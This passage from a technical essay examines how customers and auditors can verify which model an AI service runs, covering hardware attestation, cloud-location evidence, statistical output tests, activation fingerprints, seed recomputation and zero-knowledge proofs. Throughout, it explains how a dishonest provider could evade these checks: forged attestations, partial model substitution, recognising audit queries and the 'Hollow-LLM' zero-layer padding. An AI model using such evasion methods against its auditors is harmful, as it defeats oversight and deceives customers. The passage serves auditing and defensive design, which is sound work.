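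An enforced list would block keys from second-hand chips, but Meta decides which chips to list. It could extract a key from a processor before enrolling it, or open a server already enrolled, and the forged reports would carry a permitted identifier. Hess and colleagues wanted records of who had held each processor before Meta enrolled it, tamper-evident protection for the servers, and eventually outside checks of both. Without such checks, an auditor who distrusts Meta would still have to rely on Meta's assurance that the listed chips are intact.

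Intel has specified a signed alternative to a list, called Platform Ownership Endorsement. The operator signs a statement that it controls the platform with a particular identifier, and the verifier checks that the quote contains that identifier. A factory reset gives the machine a new identifier, so an owner who fears someone has copied a key can reset the machine and endorse it again. Forged quotes under the old identifier then fail. The same 2026 essay calls this the most important near-term development, but says that Intel's tools for it had not yet shipped and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD.

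### Statements about where a machine is

A customer may not know or trust the company that runs the service, but may be satisfied if the server is in a well-guarded data centre that belongs to somebody else. Ordinary attestation doesn't show this. Whether a cloud provider signs a statement that a machine is its own varies:

- Azure does so through the certificates for its virtual TPMs.
- Amazon does so in every attestation from its Nitro system, although Nitro has no memory encryption and so offers no protection from an Amazon insider with physical access.
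- Google did not do so for its ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP virtual machines when the essay appeared. It did sign tokens for Confidential Space, a managed service that runs only containers.
- OVH and OpenMetal, two smaller hosts that rent out whole servers, did not do so either.

Proof of Cloud, an alliance and registry that several blockchain projects, including Secret, joined after TEE.fail, tries to fill the gap without the provider's help. At its first level, human witnesses confirm that a particular provider controls a particular processor. This ties the processor to the place where they saw it, so the verifier has to trust them and assume that nobody has since moved or opened the machine. Sending people to inspect every processor also doesn't scale. Only this first level was working when the essay appeared, and the public registry could not yet be searched.

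The alliance's planned second level adopts a design with nearly the same name. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose what they call Data Center Execution Assurance, which combines Intel's evidence with evidence from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. Their stronger version is for a customer who rents a whole server:

1. As the server starts, an Intel feature measures the firmware, the hypervisor and the virtual TPM software, and records the results in the server's physical TPM.
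2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those records match an approved state. The physical TPM signs a digest of that key.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts the same digest in its Intel quote.
4. The verifier checks that both pieces of evidence contain its nonce, that the digests and startup measurements agree, and that the cloud provider certified the physical TPM.

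Suppose an operator runs the virtual machine at home and borrows TPM evidence from a server at Google. If the quote contains the digest of the home machine's key, it won't match the evidence from Google. Startup measurements alone can't reveal this, because two machines with identical software produce identical values. Only the provider's certificate for the TPM identifies a particular server.

The researchers built a prototype on Google's rented servers and proved that the design resists an attacker who controls all the host's software. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a hardware signature, so it doesn't cover someone with an extracted Intel key. That person would also need evidence from a certified TPM, but might rent a server from the same provider and write the digest of its virtual TPM's key into a forged quote. To rule this out, the verifier would have to know which processor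 belongs in which server.

In the weaker version, the cloud provider runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM, so the verifier has to trust the provider to operate both honestly. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a large provider would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by tampering with its own servers. This argument is reasonable for ordinary fraud, but weaker if a government orders the provider to cooperate in secret.

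Their suggestion for privacy also deserves caution. A TPM's certificates can reveal the region and the data centre, so they propose comparing the two pieces of evidence inside the virtual machine and telling the outside verifier only whether they match. This arrangement makes the second check depend on the first again. If the Intel quote is forged, there may be no virtual machine doing the comparison, and the forger can report a match. They also suggest a cryptographic proof that the certificates come from an approved provider, which would hide the details without this weakness.

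| Evidence | What it ties together | Whom the verifier newly trusts |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted processors | A chip's certificate and its owner's claim to it | Whoever keeps the list |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | The identifier in an Intel quote and an operator's signature | The operator that signs |
| Proof of Cloud, first level | A processor and the provider that witnesses found in control of it | The witnesses |
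| Data Center Execution Assurance | An Intel quote and a TPM in a provider's data centre | The provider's physical security and its certificates |

All four measures make forgery harder for someone whose key comes from a chip elsewhere. None of them stops an operator who extracts the key from its own listed machine. The chip is on the list, the witnesses saw it in the right building, and the TPM's certificate is genuine, but the operator can still use the extracted key to sign a false attestation.

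A cloud provider's statement is close to independent evidence about an AI company that rents its servers, but if the company owns the data centre, the statement comes from the company being checked.

### Testing whether two sets of answers match

A model's answers are evidence that doesn't depend on any chip's signature. The Ritual engineer's essay notes that integrity checks become stronger as more operators take part. If several run the same workload, one honest operator is enough to show that another's output differs. Adding operators weakens confidentiality, however, because each one who holds the data could leak it.

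Three kinds of test compare a provider's output with what the advertised model should produce.

| Test | What the verifier must hold | What it can detect | What a provider who recognises the test can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | The reference weights, or answers generated with them | A change in how often the service gives each answer | Send the test questions to the genuine model |
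| Activation fingerprints | The weights, prompt, answer and fingerprint | A fingerprint that comes from a different model, prompt or precision | Run the genuine model only for audited requests |
| Recomputation with a shared seed | The weights, settings, prompt, answer and seed | An answer that the model would not have chosen with that seed | Answer audited requests honestly |

Model equality testing comes from the 2024 audit by Gao and colleagues of providers that serve Llama models. It is a two-sample test, a statistical method for deciding whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. The tester puts the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each, and measures how far apart the two sets of answers are. Gao and colleagues used a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

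MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the service, k measures how similar two texts are, and E is the average. If the two distributions are the same, the three terms cancel.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and k is 1 if two answers are the same and 0 if they differ. If the trusted copy answers "yes" 80% of the time and the service does so 60% of the time, MMD² is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. With only a few sampled answers, chance alone produces some distance. To judge whether chance could explain the measured distance, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups many times, and count how often the random groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

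Zhou and colleagues report that, with an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% across a range of distortions, meaning that it detected a typical distortion about three times in four. These figures are from 2024 for Llama models and may not hold for current services. Of the 50 defences in the survey, only this test let a customer check which model a service runs without the provider's cooperation.

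The test requires reference weights. If the weights are secret, a customer can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. This may reveal a change, but it can't show that the model was the advertised one to begin with or that the provider billed for the right number of tokens.

A provider can also make the difference harder to detect by substituting a cheaper model for only a fraction f of requests, which multiplies MMD² by f². In the example, a provider that substitutes for a quarter of requests saves a quarter as much money as it would by substituting for all of them. The service then answers "yes" 75% of the time, and MMD² drops from 0.08 to 0.005, one-sixteenth of its previous value.

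A provider doesn't need to do even that if it can recognise test questions by account, network address or content. The content can give them away because test questions often come from well-known sets or arrive in identical batches. To avoid this, testers can use ordinary accounts and send the kind of requests that real customers send. In Private Processing, the relay and anonymous credentials that hide users from Meta should hide an auditor too, so only the content could give the test away. But Meta keeps its weights secret, so an outsider could compare the answers only with earlier ones.

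### Fingerprints of a model's internal values

TOPLOC is a method for fingerprinting a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce an answer. The provider records the largest activations in the last hidden layer, along with their positions, and sends a compact encoding of them. The verifier runs its own copy of the model on the same prompt and answer and compares the results. The encoding tolerates small numerical differences between GPUs, but not a different model, prompt or precision.

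The verifier's run takes less computing time than the original one because the text already exists. A model generates an answer one token at a time but can read a finished text in parallel, which is about three to ten times as fast according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025).

A dishonest provider can use the same shortcut by generating the answer with a cheaper model, running the advertised model once over the finished text, and sending a correct fingerprint. As Rinberg and colleagues point out, the fingerprint shows that the text is consistent with a run of the advertised model, but not that the model generated it. Requiring a fingerprint with every answer at least forces the provider to run the advertised model each time, which makes substitution less profitable. If the verifier asks for fingerprints only on certain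 requests, the provider can skip the advertised model on the rest.

### Recomputing the choice of each token

To detect text that another model wrote, a verifier has to check the choice of tokens. The software chooses them with a pseudorandom number generator, which produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. A verifier with the weights, settings and seed can therefore work out which token the model should have picked.

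Suppose the model gives "stay" a probability of 0.60 and "go" 0.40, and the seed produces the random number 0.55. One common method adds up the probabilities in order and picks the first token that brings the total above that number, which here is "stay". A quantised copy might give "stay" a probability of only 0.52 and would then pick "go". If legitimate hardware differences move the probability from 0.60 to 0.6003, the choice changes only if the random number falls between those two values.

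With differences of this size at every token, a 300-token answer from the quantised copy would contain about 24 mismatches, while an answer from an honest provider would usually contain none. The verifier feeds the provider's earlier tokens into its own copy of the model at each step, so one mismatch doesn't invalidate the comparisons after it.

Rinberg and colleagues cite parallel work by Karvonen and others on Token-DiFR, a method that scores tokens in this way. Within 300 tokens it separated 4-bit quantised models from full ones almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen quantised answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one.) A companion method that also compares compressed activations needed as few as two tokens. These results are far better than those of the classifiers mentioned at the start, which had neither the seed nor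 the weights.

The provider shouldn't be able to choose the seed after seeing the answer. If the answer were one word, the provider could try a few seeds until one fit. This is infeasible for a long answer, because the seed has to fit every token.

Rinberg and colleagues designed their system for a company that wants to catch one of its own servers leaking model weights in ordinary-looking answers. A separate, trusted server recomputes some of the traffic. An outside auditor could check the company in the same way, but would need a copy of the weights or a server that the company can't influence. The auditor would also need users' prompts, which a service like Private Processing is designed not to keep, so users would have to volunteer them.

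Recomputation does offer a good answer to providers that recognise tests, because the auditor can choose which answers to check after the provider has given them. If a provider substitutes a cheaper model for a fraction s of requests, and the auditor checks n answers at random, the probability of including at least one substituted answer is

1 − (1 − s)^n

For s = 1% and n = 300, this is about 95%. The provider must not be able to replace an answer once it knows which ones the auditor has chosen to check. A signed copy of the answer can settle a dispute when the customer's own copy may not. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a format in which the provider signs each request together with its answer. Guan notes that the signature doesn't prove which weights ran, but here it commits the provider to an answer before anyone decides whether to audit it.

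### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

All three tests are awkward if the weights are secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. For a language model, the provider publishes the architecture A, which includes the number and size of the layers, and a commitment to the weights. Like a digest, the commitment fixes the weights without revealing them. For a prompt x and an answer y, the provider then supplies a proof, which the verifier accepts only if

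there are weights W that match the commitment, and A with weights W turns x into y

The proof relies on mathematics rather than a chip, so an extracted attestation key doesn't help anyone forge it. In that respect it is the most independent of the checks, but it also requires the most computation. zkLLM, one of the leading systems, takes up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. zkGPT takes about 25 seconds for GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. A provider would therefore prove only selected answers, some time after giving them.

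In July 2026, Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, showed that a provider can produce valid proofs for a large model while serving a much smaller one. Each block of a language model adds a correction to its input:

x → x + F(x)

If all the weights in F are zero, the correction is zero and the block passes x on unchanged. Suppose a provider has a 20-layer model and declares an 80-layer one. It puts the real model in the first 20 layers, fills the other 60 with zeros, and commits to the result. The two models give identical answers to every prompt, so the provider can serve customers with the 20-layer model at roughly a quarter of the cost. When an auditor asks for a proof, the provider adds the trivial calculations for the 60 zero layers and produces a valid proof for 80 layers. The verifier can't see the zeros because the proof hides the weights.

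A second construction makes the model look wider by copying each internal value several times, keeping the copies from mixing, and merging them at the end. Neither construction requires training or changes the small model's answers. A provider can also delay its responses so that their speed doesn't reveal the small model.

Gong and colleagues stress that the proof system isn't broken. A valid proof shows that the answer matches what the committed weights would give, but it doesn't show whether those are the weights the user expects or how much work the provider did. They found that glossaries from two cryptocurrency companies, Ledger and CoinGecko, describe such proofs as confirming a model's size.

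The attack doesn't work on public weights, because anyone can compare the commitment with the published model. With secret weights, somebody has to inspect them once and record the commitment. After that, each proof ties an answer to the inspected model. An attested digest of secret weights has the same limit, because a server can load a hollow model and measure it accurately.

### An attestation and an output test combined

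The auditor in the earlier examples began 90% confident in a provider. Dishonest stacks passed attestation 5% of the time, which gave a likelihood ratio of 20. Suppose the auditor now adds a model equality test that wrongly fails 5% of honest services and catches 77.4% of dishonest ones (the 2024 figure).

If the test is independent of the attestation, a dishonest provider that has passed attestation has a 22.6% chance of passing the test. The test's likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.226, or about 4.2, and the combined ratio for the attestation and the test is about 84. If every provider that can forge an attestation also recognises the test questions and sends them to the genuine model, dishonest providers that have passed attestation pass the test as often as honest ones, so the test's ratio is 1.

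| Evidence | Dishonest providers that pass the output test, having passed attestation | Combined ratio | Remaining chance of dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation only | – | 20 | 1 in 181 |
| Attestation and an independent test | 22.6% | 84 | 1 in 758 |
| Half the forgers recognise the test | 58.8% | 32 | 1 in 292 |
| All the forgers recognise the test | 95% | 20 | 1 in 181 |

A provider that makes the effort to obtain a stolen key will probably also watch for auditors, so the last two rows are more realistic than the second for an openly announced test. The second row is more realistic if the provider cannot recognise the test questions, or if its attestation passes only because the measurements accidentally omit something.

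The auditor should also decide in advance how to respond to a failure. Even with the independent test, a single failure after a passed attestation lowers the auditor's confidence only to about 92%, because one honest service in 20 also fails. A second failure would lower it to about 43% if honest failures happen by chance. If they have a lasting cause, such as a different type of GPU or rounding method, the honest service will fail every time, and repeating the test will only make the auditor more confident of a false accusation.
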